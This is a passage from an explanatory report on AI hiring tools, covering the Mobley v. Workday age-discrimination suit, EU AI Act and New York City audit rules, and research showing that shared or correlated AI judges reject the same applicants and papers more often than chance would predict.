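The main American case concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued the company in February 2023. In 2025 a federal court in California let him invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age-discrimination claim. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action* explains that the court reasoned these applicants shared a complaint about Workday's use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants.

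The claim rests on disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages one group more than another, even if nobody intended that. Workday argued that federal age law gives this protection to employees but not to applicants, according to HR Dive. Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed, and in July 2026 she refused to let the company appeal immediately. In June she had also allowed claims under California law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates.

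In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil-rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order doesn't stop private individuals such as Mobley from suing.

The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must keep logs, tell applicants that they are using the system and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned software that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical and safety uses.

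New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. Its guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers for the audit. Bommasani and colleagues point out that pooling can hide problems like the one they found in the pymetrics models, which passed in aggregate but failed for particular jobs.

### When many institutions share one judge

If many employers use the same AI judge, a single error can get an applicant rejected by all of them instead of just one. Suppose two employers each reject 42% of applicants. Among people who apply to both, about 18% would be rejected twice if the employers decided independently, compared with 42% if they used the same model.

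Most employers in the pymetrics data had their own models, but the models' decisions were correlated. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If ten models each rejected 42% of applicants independently, all ten would reject about one applicant in 6,000. That comparison is crude, since some jobs are harder to get, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than chance would predict after accounting for each job's rejection rate.

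Some correlation is legitimate, because independent employers would also tend to reject the same unsuitable people. The researchers compared their data with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 made-up résumés to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, repeated rejections were no more common than expected by chance. But the economists had designed the résumés to be about equally attractive, so the firms had few real differences in quality to agree on. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of the correlation comes from sharing a vendor.

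The vendor's rules contain a more obvious source of shared error. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and every employer they applied to in that time received scores based on the same session. If someone played badly because of a headache, that session would affect their scores at all of those employers.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. But applicants would have needed to apply for about 25 jobs to reduce their chance of being rejected for all of them below one in 1,000, compared with ten jobs if the models' decisions had been independent.

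*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that employers who share a judge don't leave more people without jobs. If the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, so is the number of people left over, and a shared algorithm only changes who they are. The same holds for a fixed number of grants. This is a good reply to the claim that shared judges increase exclusion overall, but it doesn't address the harm to a person whom every employer rejects for the same mistaken reason.

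Sharing a ranking can also hurt the institutions that use it. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model (*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, 2021), firms take turns hiring. If two firms use the same ranking, the second always gets its second choice. If each makes its own ranking, the second firm can often hire its favourite because the first chose someone else. Each firm may have a reason to adopt the shared ranking because it is more accurate, yet both may hire better people on average if neither adopts it.

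In publishing, a rejected paper gets another chance because the next journal uses different reviewers. AI reviewers differ less from one another than human reviewers do. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, pairs of AI reviewers raised overlapping points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers, even though the AI reviewers came from three companies. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that systems built from shared components will produce more similar outcomes. If so, journals that write their own prompts for the same model may still reject the same papers. Using a different company's model would help somewhat, but leading AI judges make many of the same mistakes, so journals that want to preserve the second chance will probably need to keep some human reviewers.
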